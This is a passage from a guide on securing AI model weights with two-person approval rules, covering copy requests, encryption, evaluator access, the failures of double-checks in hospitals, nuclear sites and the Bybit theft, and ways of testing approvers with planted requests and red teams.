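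| Copying to a new cluster | The whole model, to the developer's own machines | Yes, by deleting the copy | Two approvers and a security executive |
| Export to a cloud partner | The whole model, to machines the partner runs | Only with the partner's help | Two approvers, one for the technical details and one for the contract, and an executive |
| Installation at a customer or government site | The whole model, to a building the developer cannot freely enter | Only with the customer's help, and it is hard to verify | As for a cloud partner, after an inspection of the site |
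| Access for outside evaluators | Anything from a few answers to the whole model | Mostly, if the weights stay on the developer's machines | Two approvers for each evaluation; the rules for exports if weights leave |
| Public release | The whole model, to anyone | No | The chief executive and the board, then two approvers for the upload |
| Changes to access rules or to code that reads weights | Nothing at first, then possibly everything | It can reverse the change, but not a theft that followed | Two approvers, one from security, and a 24-hour wait |

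A checkpoint is a version of the weights that a training program saves partway through a run. These programs save and reload checkpoints all day, so the approval in the table applies only when a person wants to read one, for example to find out why a run went wrong. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, needs less scrutiny because the weights stay where they are, so it makes sense to approve each researcher once rather than approve every job.

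The developer can inspect a new cluster and delete the files on it, but after an export it must rely on the recipient to do both. If the exported weights leak, the model becomes public without any preparation for its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights of a closed model would pose risks similar to those of an open release, potentially without any of the mitigations.

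RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model after its deliberate public release. The upload still needs two approvers, because an engineer could attach the wrong files and publish a model that the board never discussed.

Changes to the access rules also need safeguards, even though no weights move when an engineer edits a permission. Barrett and colleagues note that the authorization policy itself may become one of a company's most security-sensitive files. At SL3, RAND requires a second approval for changes to sensitive code and says nobody should be able to bypass it, for instance with a command that forces a change through. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an intruder who had taken over two employees' computers overnight could propose and approve a harmful change before anyone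 woke up.

### What the approvers agree to

Starting at SL3, RAND requires several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each authorized copy of the full weights. The approval covers a number of copies that the developer sets in advance. The developer must keep every copy within its access controls, and monitor and record the copying. RAND's examples of authorized copying are setting up a new data center and duplicating a production model.

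The rule is stricter than the advice to reserve executive approval for exports. A developer that isn't aiming for SL3 could reasonably let its ordinary approvers handle routine copies. A developer that is aiming for SL3 needs a second executive who can approve copies when the security chief is away, because a chief who is unavailable 20 percent of the time would delay one copy in five. RAND does not say how many people "multiple" means. It also refers to copying "the full weights," which, read literally, would not cover copying 90 percent of them and might not cover copying the 250-gigabyte version with 4 bits per weight.

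A developer can close that gap when it defines which operations need two people. Control AC-3(2) in NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1* requires dual authorization for certain commands and actions, but leaves each organization to list them. Two developers can both meet the control even if one applies it to every copy of its weights and the other only to deleting user accounts, so judging a developer's claim requires knowing what it listed. For weights, the entry might be "any command that copies or exports, at once or in stages, more than 1 percent of a model's weights, in any format." The threshold follows RAND, which considers it unclear whether 1 percent of the weights would be useful to a thief.

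NIST also tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. Opening a data center is not such a case, and emergency access needs separate rules.

Google uses multi-party authorization, and Barrett and colleagues say it has benefits beyond guarding against mistakes, lone insiders and stolen accounts. If the company keeps a tamper-resistant record of the reviews, investigators can use it later. Customers may also feel more comfortable knowing that nobody can make a change alone.

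The protection from a second approver depends on what that person approves. Companies often use multi-party authorization for broad access, such as membership of a group that can administer live systems. Barrett and colleagues prefer approval of one action through a small, single-purpose interface, because the approver can then be much more confident about what they are authorizing. For weights, the second person would approve "copy this model to that data center" rather than two hours of administrator access. If they approve administrator access, the log may show only that a session took place, and a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record the commands typed during it.

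### A request to copy one terabyte

Suppose the developer is opening a data center and wants to use it to serve the 1-terabyte model to customers. A storage engineer files this request.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | The storage engineer, acting personally and not through an AI agent |
| Reason | The number of the project ticket for opening the data center |
| Model | The full production model, 1 terabyte in 200 files |
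| Fingerprint | One hash that covers all 200 files |
| Source | The main weight storage |
| Destination | The new data center's storage cluster, with its cryptographic identity |
| Number of copies | 1 |
| Expiry | 24 hours after the last approval |
| Deletion | In six months, with a named person responsible |

The developer hashes each of the model's 200 files, puts the hashes in a list and then hashes the list, because a hash of a single file would cover only 5 gigabytes of the model.

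The copy takes just under a day, most of which is waiting for people.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The storage engineer logs in with a hardware key and files the request |
| 10:01 | Software compares the request with the ticket and the lists of models and data centers, then assigns two approvers |
| 11:30 | An infrastructure engineer from another team approves |
| 14:00 | A security engineer approves |
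| 16:00 | The chief information security officer approves, and the 24 hours begin |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The storage engineer logs in again and starts the copy |
| 9:01 | The new cluster proves its identity, and the key server releases a key |
| 9:02 to 9:19 | The files cross a 10-gigabit line |
| 9:19 to 9:36 | The new cluster checks the files |
| 9:40 | The system closes the permission and adds the copy to the inventory |
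| Six months later | Two people delete the copy |

### From the reason to the signature

If the request form accepts any text as a reason, people will write "maintenance" and approvers will get used to it. Barrett and colleagues describe Google's use of *structured justifications*, in which an employee cites a bug, ticket or case number that software can look up. When a support agent opens a customer's payment details, for example, software can verify that the details belong to the customer in the cited case. In the copying example, software can reject the request if the ticket is closed or is for a different data center. It should also flag a ticket that the requester opened that morning, since an insider can open one for an invented project.

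RAND requires hardware keys for sensitive actions at SL2 and above. The user must confirm each action with the key, though one confirmation may also cover actions within a short time, such as 60 seconds. A thief could collect a password and a texted code on a fake login page and use them immediately, but a hardware key works only on the genuine site. Without repeated confirmation, someone who found an engineer's computer unlocked could file a request.

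A hardware key gives less protection if the computer itself is infected. Barrett and colleagues see this as a weakness in multi-party authorization, because the requester and approvers in a large organization often use the same kind of centrally managed workstation. An attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several. For very risky operations, they describe a further check called *three-factor authorization*. The requester sees the operation on a phone with tighter security than the workstation, and the operation doesn't run until they confirm it there.

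The phone stops an intruder who controls the company's workstations, but not a dishonest requester, who would press the button. Barrett and colleagues therefore consider it no defense against insiders by itself, but very strong when combined with a second person's approval, even if that person approves through an ordinary web page.

The approval screen should take its contents from the command that will run, not from the requester's description of it. Otherwise the requester can describe one transfer and carry out another. The screen should also translate the fields into terms a person can check. Few people can recognize a 64-character hash, but "full production model, 1 terabyte" is hard to mistake for a small test model. The screen can also show the data center's name and owner beside its cryptographic identity.

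The approvers must also be able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues consider the system of little value if the technology or the social situation does not let people do so. They warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterward, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals.

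Each approver signs the fields of the request with a hardware key, and the transfer program runs only a command that matches the fields in all three signatures. If the signatures did not cover the fingerprint, the requester could swap the files after the last approval. If they did not cover the destination, the requester could send the right model to the wrong place. If the approval did not state the number of copies, the requester could use it to make ten. If it had no expiry time, a thief who took over the engineer's account a year later could still use it.

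A limit on the number of copies is hard to apply when a transfer fails partway. If the connection drops after 600 gigabytes and the system counts the attempt as the one permitted copy, the engineer must collect three new approvals. But if failed attempts do not count, someone could repeatedly stop transfers just before the end and keep the partial files. A reasonable solution is to let the transfer resume to the same destination, and to delete the partial files if it has not finished by the expiry time.

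NIST points out that when an organization revokes someone's access, the change may not take effect until that person next tries to open the file. A transfer still running when the approval expires at 16:00 on Tuesday could therefore continue unless the program checks the time as it sends the data.

### Moving and checking the files

The stored files are encrypted, so the three approvals can restrain people only if nobody, including an administrator, can get the decryption key without them. A quorum rule on a hardware security module (HSM) enforces this, because the device itself counts the signatures before it allows the key to be used.

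Before releasing anything, the key server must also verify where the weights are going. NIST control AC-4(17) covers identifying and authenticating both ends of a transfer. A network address is poor evidence, because an administrator can assign it to a different machine. In the example, the new cluster instead proves that it holds the private key matching a public key that staff recorded during installation.

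The key server then creates a new key for this copy alone. The transfer program decrypts the weights at the source and re-encrypts them with the new key as it sends them. If every data center used the same key, destroying it to delete one copy would make all the others unreadable, and a theft at one site would endanger every copy.

**The transfer.** At full speed, the 10-gigabit line would transfer the terabyte in a little over 13 minutes, but lines seldom reach full speed. At 80 percent of that speed, the transfer takes 16 minutes and 40 seconds, as in the timeline. At the same efficiency, it would take almost three hours on a 1-gigabit line and 100 seconds on a 100-gigabit line.

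Starting at SL2, RAND forbids sending unencrypted weights over public or unencrypted channels, since anyone with access to the line could record them. But encryption also prevents the developer's own equipment from inspecting outgoing traffic. NIST's control AC-4(4) addresses this by having organizations decrypt such traffic, block it or cut the connection. The developer in the example could block any large encrypted transfer out of weight storage unless it matches an open permission. Without that block, a thief could encrypt a second copy and send it while the security team was expecting heavy traffic.

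A developer that caps the output of its weight servers cannot use the capped connection for a full copy. Under RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent a year, copying the terabyte would take 20 years. Thiergart and colleagues require transfers above their own limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this requirement may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

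A drive works well enough for an occasional copy. A courier who delivers the terabyte in 24 hours averages about 93 megabits per second, roughly a hundredth of the line's full speed. The courier could also lose the drive or hand it to someone else, so the developer should keep the key until staff at the destination confirm that the right drive has arrived with its seals intact.

At the destination, the new cluster decrypts the files, calculates the 200 hashes and compares the final hash with the one the approvers signed. This check takes another 16 minutes and 40 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. If one file arrived damaged, the source can resend its 5 gigabytes in about 5 seconds. If the developer skips the check, it may serve customers from a damaged or altered model, or discover months later that the wrong model is at the site.

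A matching hash shows that the right files arrived, but other data could also have left the source, so the developer should compare the total amount sent with the size of the model. If 1.25 terabytes left during the copy of a 1-terabyte model, the extra 250 gigabytes would be enough for a 4-bit version of it. Someone must also confirm that the new cluster's access list contains only the people named in the plan, since the copy could otherwise give more staff direct access to the weights.

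### Recording and deleting the copy

The log entry should contain every field of the request, the three signatures, the times and the result of each check. Barrett and colleagues consider logs most useful when they record specific actions, such as an employee installing a file with a particular hash. Software can compare an entry such as "The storage engineer copied the model with this fingerprint to this cluster" with the approval. Without the entry, the developer's next inventory may omit the copy, and nobody will know to guard or delete it.

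Starting at SL2, RAND requires developers to keep such records in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. NIST control AU-9(5), reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, goes further by requiring two people to approve moving audit records, deleting them, or both, as each organization chooses. For weights, the control should cover both, because an insider who cannot delete a record may be able to move it somewhere investigators will not look.

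Six months later, the developer replaces the model and no longer needs the old copy. The staff first stop the servers running it, because those servers hold decrypted weights in memory. Next they erase the files and destroy this copy's key, so that any forgotten backup of the encrypted files is also unreadable. Finally, they search the data center for model files that someone may have saved without encryption.

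Deletion should require two people, since one person alone could destroy the last good copy of a model by mistake or out of spite. NIST lists its controls for backups and for erasing storage media as related to dual authorization. If the deletion date passes without a deletion or an approved extension, the key server should stop supplying the key to servers that restart. Otherwise, a model that no longer matters to anyone at the company can stay on the network for years and still be useful to a thief.

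The proof of deletion consists of the serial numbers of the erased drives, the results of the search, and a signed record that the HSM destroyed the key. This is good evidence that the staff deleted the copies they knew about. It cannot rule out that someone made another copy during the six months, so the logs for that period should be kept after the weights are deleted.

### When the destination belongs to someone else

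If the same terabyte goes to a cloud partner, the approvers can no longer assume that the destination is secure. NIST's control AC-3(9) permits an organization to release information outside its systems only if the recipient has the safeguards the organization specified and the organization validates that the information is appropriate for release. When software cannot determine whether the recipient's safeguards are adequate, NIST suggests periodic inspections, tests or a formal agreement.

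The request therefore needs more fields, including the contract, the date and result of the last inspection, and the partner staff who have access to the machines. It also needs a more careful definition of the number of copies, because cloud storage commonly keeps several replicas of every file, and "1 copy" may mean three sets of the weights, plus backups. The contract should either permit a stated number of replicas and backups or forbid them.

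At SL3, RAND allows a cloud provider to store weights if the network is dedicated to sensitive data and the machines are not shared with other organizations. Any supplier whose staff could access sensitive material must match the developer's security. For SL4, RAND suspects that standard cloud service will not be enough and requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

The developer can keep some control by holding the decryption key. The partner's servers then have to request the key each time they load the model, and the developer can refuse when the contract ends or after a break-in. This works well against a thief who steals drives from the partner's building, but a dishonest partner could still save the decrypted weights the first time the model runs, unless confidential computing prevents it.

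Customer and government sites make this harder because they may be offline, in which case the key has to be at the site. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware that would itself enforce custody of the weights, and adds that it could help countries verify one another's commitments about where and how a model runs. Until such a product exists, a developer that installs a model in someone else's building should assume that the owner can eventually read the weights, and should install only models it would trust that owner to hold.

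### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need a different arrangement because they usually have to study a model without owning a copy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the risks of such access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. The study covers companies and independent researchers who evaluate closed models, but not regulators, so its conclusions apply only loosely to cloud partners, customers and government sites.

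The report uses three levels of access, which other researchers had proposed.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Does it require the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, or black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | No |
| AL2, or grey-box | Also see some internal signals and fine-tune the model | No, if the developer provides suitable interfaces |
| AL3, or white-box | Examine everything, including weights and training data | Yes |

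Refusing AL3 to everyone would best protect the weights, but it would weaken the evaluations. Hurel and colleagues say that white-box access probably gives the most accurate assessment of a model's risks. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate. Approvers should ask which tests the evaluator plans to run and grant the lowest access level that supports them.

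Even AL3 does not require an export. Hurel and colleagues recommend several safeguards against theft, including "no-export environments," in which evaluators work with the weights but cannot take them out. If the researchers who received LLaMA had worked on Meta's servers instead, someone would have had to get the files off those servers before leaking them.

Suppose two evaluators need six weeks of white-box access to the 1-terabyte model. The approvers would authorize those two people, by name, to use a specific isolated system until a specific date. Beforehand, the developer would assess the evaluators' security and screen both of them, as Hurel and colleagues advise. The evaluators would log in with hardware keys, and the developer would record and review their sessions. The contract would require them to report any breach and to destroy their data at the end, including notes and transcripts,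 which can reveal how to get around a model's safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of seven types of access, using published research, known incidents and the experts' views. They rate permission to read a model's internals, including the weights, as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals is rated medium for theft and high for tampering. They call the ratings indicative, and at least one looks wrong for weights. For people who can only read the internals, they mark the risk that access continues after the agreed period as not applicable. But if the two evaluators' accounts still worked in month four, a thief who took over either one could have weeks to extract the model unnoticed.

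Their safeguards against this danger include credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for ending each evaluation and a search for dormant accounts. They assign every technical safeguard to the developer and divide most of the procedures and all of the contract terms between the two sides. That division works while the weights are on the developer's machines. After an export, the recipient runs the machines, so the developer has to write many of the technical safeguards into the contract and send someone to check them.

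## How a second approval fails, and how to test it

Approvers can complete every check on a request and still approve something they should have refused. In September 2022, an attacker wore down an Uber contractor. Uber said the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password and then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent a confirmation request to the contractor, who refused at first but eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal tools.

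Each new prompt gives the attacker another chance. If a person accepts 10 percent of false prompts, the chance that they accept at least one of ten is 65 percent. This is one more reason to let a single refusal block a request for weights. It also helps if approval requires more than a tap, such as typing the name of the destination.

### Approval by habit

Approvers may stop paying attention even when nobody is pressuring them, because nearly every request they see is legitimate. If one request in a thousand is bad and a developer handles one request a week, its approvers will see a bad one about every 19 years.

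*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how guards at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, got used to false alarms in much the same way. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, crossed four fences and set off several detectors. Nobody checked the alarms until the protesters had been hammering for some time on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months.

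### Double-checks in hospitals

The most direct evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to verify a drug before one of them gives it. In an independent check, each nurse verifies the details without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug while handing over the syringe.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three were of good quality, of which one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agreed that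 good studies were scarce but disputed the review's conclusion and argued for using independent checks selectively.

A developer that only counts signatures can miss second approvals that weren't independent, as a study of medication checks at a children's hospital in Sydney shows. In 2016 observers watched 298 nurses there give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these, and nurses completed some kind of double-check for 93.5 percent of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. Counting any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without.

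The Sydney comparison is too imprecise to show that the checks were useless, because only 231 of those doses lacked a complete check. The results are compatible with anything from a 35 percent cut in the odds of an error to a 21 percent increase. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to judge that method. For drugs where the policy let nurses choose whether to double-check, the doses they double-checked had fewer errors, 29 per 100 against 37 for the rest. Less experienced nurses asked for these checks more often, which suggests that people use a second opinion better when they know they are unsure. An approval system could therefore let any approver call in a colleague.

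*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports a randomized trial of independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked through simulated drug rounds with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked independently. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7 percent.

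The second nurse helped, but less than an independent check would have. If two nurses each missed 33.7 percent of errors independently, together they would miss 11.4 percent. The pairs missed 22.3 percent, so the second nurse removed only about a third of the misses. If a second approver for weight requests reduced misses by the same proportion, two approvers who each let through 10 percent of bad requests alone would together let through 6.6 percent, rather than the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent.

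The whole gain came from nurses with at least five years of experience, whose detection rate rose from 63.2 percent alone to 82.5 percent in pairs. Less experienced nurses did no better in pairs. They also caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, which suggests *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. A developer should therefore be wary of counting two new approvers as two checks.

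How much a second check helps also depends on the kind of error. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a 2018 simulation in which single checks caught a wrong vial 54 percent of the time and double-checks caught it every time. When the error was in a dose that nurses had to calculate from the patient's weight, single checks caught it only 9 percent of the time and double-checks 33 percent. In another study it cites, adding a checklist item that specifically prompted verification of the patient's identity raised detection of wrong-patient errors from 15 to 80 percent. An approval screen could likewise show the question "Does this data center belong to us?" instead of "Do you approve?"

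These findings apply only partly to model weights. Nurses check many doses per shift amid interruptions, and the errors they look for are accidents. An approver of weights sees few requests and can spend an hour on each, but someone may have designed the request to look right. Software can also enforce independence by hiding the first vote, which a busy ward cannot do. In both settings, people will probably record some checks that they did not really make. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies often measure whether someone documented a second check, which is weak evidence that the person checked independently.

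### When each checker relies on the other

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. A new guard may be working for the attackers. Guards who know that others are on watch may make less effort, which is a form of social loafing. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

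All three reasons can apply to weights, although the first depends on how many people can approve an export, not on how many must agree. The second applies when an approver assumes that a colleague has read the request. Bunn and Sagan describe such a misunderstanding before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, in which an army psychiatrist killed 13 people. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was monitoring his communications with a suspected terrorist, and neither was. The third could apply to a developer that has just added an approver, which might feel safe enough to export its models more often.

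Critics replied that Sagan had shown the effect was possible but not how large it was. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reworked one of Sagan's examples, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with the sixth guard. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard lowers effectiveness by a percentage of what remains, in which case it never reaches zero. The same arithmetic applies to approvers if any one of them can stop a bad request.

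| Approvers who must all agree | Each addition takes 15 points off everyone's detection rate | Each addition reduces everyone's rate by 15 percent | Each addition reduces everyone's rate by 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The table shows the chance that at least one approver catches a bad request. A second approver helps under all three assumptions, but how much a fourth helps depends on which assumption is true. Bunn wanted security managers to settle the question with data from realistic exercises. He also argued that Sagan had missed an advantage of a larger staff, since a very small one may not have enough people to run a two-person rule.

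Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarizes other replies. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. This matters for weight exports because a request can have two approvals but only one check on each point. If an engineer checks the destination and a lawyer checks the contract, no second person checks the destination when the engineer is careless.

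Ghaffarzadegan also simulated a guard force that kept growing, and infiltration by insiders eventually made security worse. Reduced effort by guards wasted resources and added to the damage. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. Because the model was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent but provides little evidence of how strong the effects are in practice.

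### An approver who cannot see the request

Even attentive approvers fail if their screen shows false information. On February 21, 2025, hackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. Bybit held the funds in a wallet that required three people to sign each transaction. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer.

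The signers worked through a web page from an outside supplier, Safe. The hackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group, had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. The page worked normally for everyone until a Bybit signer was about to approve a transfer from that wallet. It then submitted a different transaction for signature, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. Sygnia's forensic investigators concluded that nobody had breached Bybit's own infrastructure, CTech reported.

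Rivas and colleagues infer that the page still showed the signers the transfer they expected. Some hardware signing devices could have displayed the real transaction, but its crucial part was a long string of code that few people can read. One visible field differed from an ordinary transfer, but it might not have raised suspicion because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January.

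A transfer program that runs only what the approvers signed would not have helped Bybit, because the signatures were valid for the malicious transaction. Approvers need a second, independent display, such as a signing device that itself translates the destination into a name. Rivas and colleagues also suggest a simpler wallet, limited to the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, and a separate service that checks every transaction against fixed policies. For weights, the key server could refuse any destination that is not on the developer's list, however many people have signed.

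A program that looks for unusual requests is a weaker substitute. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* quotes an expert who warns that when attackers gain privileged access by deception, their transactions may look normal to such tools.

### Two approvers misled by the same cause

Bybit's three signers gave it little more protection than one would have, because all three relied on Safe's page. Ten signers using that page would probably have approved the transaction too. Design specialist Don Norman gives a mechanical example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). A DC-10 airliner's redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut every line.

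A developer can look for such weak points by listing everything its approvers both rely on, which usually includes the approval page, the project ticket and the colleague who answers their questions. If the requester wrote the ticket and also answers the questions, both approvers are checking the requester's claims against other claims by the requester. At least one of them should consult a source that the requester does not control, such as by calling the manager of the new data center at a number from the company directory.

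### Routes and exceptions outside the rule

Some people will go around the approvers. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, most of whom used their knowledge of the security measures to create access paths their employers did not know about. Honest staff also create such paths. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers will defeat a rule that stops them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door. An engineer who expects to wait a day for each approval may keep a private copy of the weights, and the approval log will then look better because it contains fewer requests.

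Exceptions approved by management open similar gaps. In the mid-2000s Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving a vault had to pass two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. Every Thursday, fumes from a medical laboratory next door set off the American monitor, so the staff turned it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Every employee knew the best day for a theft. A developer creates the same opportunity if it suspends the second approval during a weekly maintenance window.

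Most exceptions to a two-person rule start with a good reason and a promise to end them soon. Suppose a developer grants four a month and forgets to close one in ten. After a year, about five forgotten exceptions will still be open. If each lets 20 engineers access a copy of the weights without approval, up to 100 people may be exempt from the rule. Exceptions should therefore expire automatically, and renewing one should require the same approvals as granting it.

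### Planting requests that approvers should refuse

The most direct test of approvers is to send them bad requests and count how many they approve. The transfer program must reject these requests even if the approvers accept them. Before the test begins, two people who are not approvers can list the bad requests and give the list's hash to the staff who keep the logs, so that the test requests can be distinguished from real attempts.

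The test requests should vary in difficulty, because in the hospital simulations people noticed a wrong vial far more easily than a wrong calculation. A request with an unknown destination is an easy test, like the wrong vial. A harder one might ask for a "small test model" whose files add up to 250 gigabytes, or cite a genuine ticket for a different project.

Any approval of an obviously bad request is a poor result, but a test with no such approvals proves less than it appears to. If approvers would let through 10 percent of bad requests, they will still refuse all ten in a ten-request test 35 percent of the time. Even 30 correct refusals in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 correct refusals in a row. A developer with 52 real requests a year cannot plant that many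 test requests without its approvers noticing, and approvers who expect a test are more careful than usual. The developer can combine results from several years and include tests that use the more frequent requests for time-limited access.

Showing each planted request to two approvers separately also shows whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approves 10 out of 50 requests and their mistakes are unrelated, about two requests should be approved by both. If both approve the same eight, the second approval adds very little, and the developer should find out what misled both approvers.

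A record of which fields the approvers open can reveal neglect, but planted requests are still needed to test whether approvers notice problems in what they open. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check, which is the kind of neglect such a record could reveal. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step without noticing the mistake.

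### Matching every copy to an approval

Planted requests test people's judgment but cannot find copies made without a request. To find those, the developer has to compare the copies that exist with the approvals it gave. Suppose its records show one original, 14 approved copies and nine confirmed deletions. A search of the network should find six sets of the weights. If it finds eight, two need an explanation. If it finds five, someone may have deleted a copy without recording it, or the search may have missed one.

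The comparison should use each copy's fingerprint and location as well as the total, because an unapproved copy and an unrecorded deletion cancel out in a simple count. The staff who make copies should not run the comparison. The developer also needs a trustworthy starting list, which the NSA lacked when it tried to show that it had reduced privileged access.

A perfect match can mislead, because the search may have missed some copies. The security team can estimate how much the search misses by hiding decoys, harmless files with the structure of a model, in places where real copies might be. If the search finds seven out of ten decoys and eight real copies, the developer may have 11 or 12 real copies. Ten decoys give only a rough estimate. No search of the developer's own network will find a copy that a thief has taken elsewhere.

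### Refusal rates and decision times

The refusal rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret by itself. If approvers refuse 2 out of 200 requests, the other 198 may all have been good, or the approvers may not have been reading them.

Planted bad requests help show whether approvers refuse few real requests because few are bad or because they miss the bad ones. Suppose they have refused two real requests. If they refuse 95 percent of the planted ones, nearly all the real requests were probably sound. If they refuse only 20 percent, the two refusals imply about ten bad requests, eight of which were approved. This assumes that both refusals were justified and that approvers catch real bad requests at the same rate as planted ones. Two refusals are too few for a reliable estimate, so the result is only a reason to look more closely.

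A high refusal rate doesn't prove that approvers are vigilant either, because they may be rejecting typing errors that software should have caught, or trying to meet a target. The developer should record the reason for each refusal and compare approvers with one another. If the system assigns requests at random and one approver refuses 6 percent while four others refuse none over several years, someone should read a sample of what the four approved.

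Decision time is most useful for flagging approvals that need a closer look. An approver who opens a request with nine fields and signs it five seconds later has probably not compared the destination with anything. A second approver regularly signing within a minute of the first suggests that the two are talking to each other or relying on each other's judgment.

Long decision times are less informative, because the approver may have left the page open while doing something else. In the Sydney hospital, the second nurse averaged 6.4 minutes per check, but the required checks had no measurable effect on errors. If managers set a minimum time, approvers will learn to wait before they click. It is more useful to compare how long the same person spends on routine requests and on planted ones, because someone who approves both equally quickly is not reading them.

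### The age of open exceptions

The developer should record who approved each exception, whom it covers, which copies of the weights those people can access, and when it ends. An exception still in use after its end date is a clear failure. One that managers have renewed three times has probably become a permanent change to the rule without anyone reviewing it as one.

The report to management should give the age of the oldest exception and the number of people each exception covers. An average age can hide an old exception. If nine exceptions are two days old and a tenth is 182 days old, the average is only 20 days. The report should count age from the day of the first approval, or staff can make an old exception look new by closing and reopening it. The reported age will also fall if managers write the oldest exception into the normal policy, so reviewers should compare the current policy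 with last year's.

An empty list of exceptions may mean only that people have stopped recording them. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2001 US government report with a photograph of a security door wide open at a Russian nuclear site. The staff had propped it open on the day the American auditors visited, which suggests they did not consider it an exception. Reviewers should look for settings that disable the second approval, whether or not a form exists for them.

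### Outside red teams

A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, can look for routes that the developer's staff didn't think to list. The testers can try to obtain a decoy model so that no real weights are at risk. Their instructions should allow two of them to pose as cooperating insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes in which insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of cases, yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

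The worst result is that the testers obtain the decoy and nobody notices. If they obtain it but an alarm goes off within ten minutes, the developer has a flaw to fix but also some evidence that its monitoring works. The test report should therefore state how long detection took as well as whether the testers obtained the decoy.

A good test result means little if the defenders knew about the attack in advance. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that the company guarding Y-12 had been cheating in mock attacks for years. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings would be targeted and how many attackers there would be, and replaced less prepared guards with better-prepared ones. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded hits from the attackers' laser weapons. The company received ratings of "outstanding"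 and $2.2 million in bonuses. A developer can avoid part of this problem by having its board or an outside body hire the red team, and by not tying anyone's bonus to a clean report.

Testers may also find nothing because they had only two weeks, or because their contract put the cloud provider off limits. Bunn and Sagan quote a maxim from a team at Argonne National Laboratory that an assessment that finds few or no vulnerabilities is "worthless and wrong." The maxim is too strong for a small system that has been tested many times, but it is fair for a first test. Before accepting a clean report, the developer should ask which routes on its own list the testers tried.

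Test results also go out of date. Each US nuclear power plant faced a mock attack about once every eight years before September 11, 2001, and about once every three years afterward, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*. Even three years is too long for a developer whose storage, software and staff change every few months. A red-team test every year, and after any major change to the approval system, would be better.

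## What the rule costs in time, and how to lower the cost

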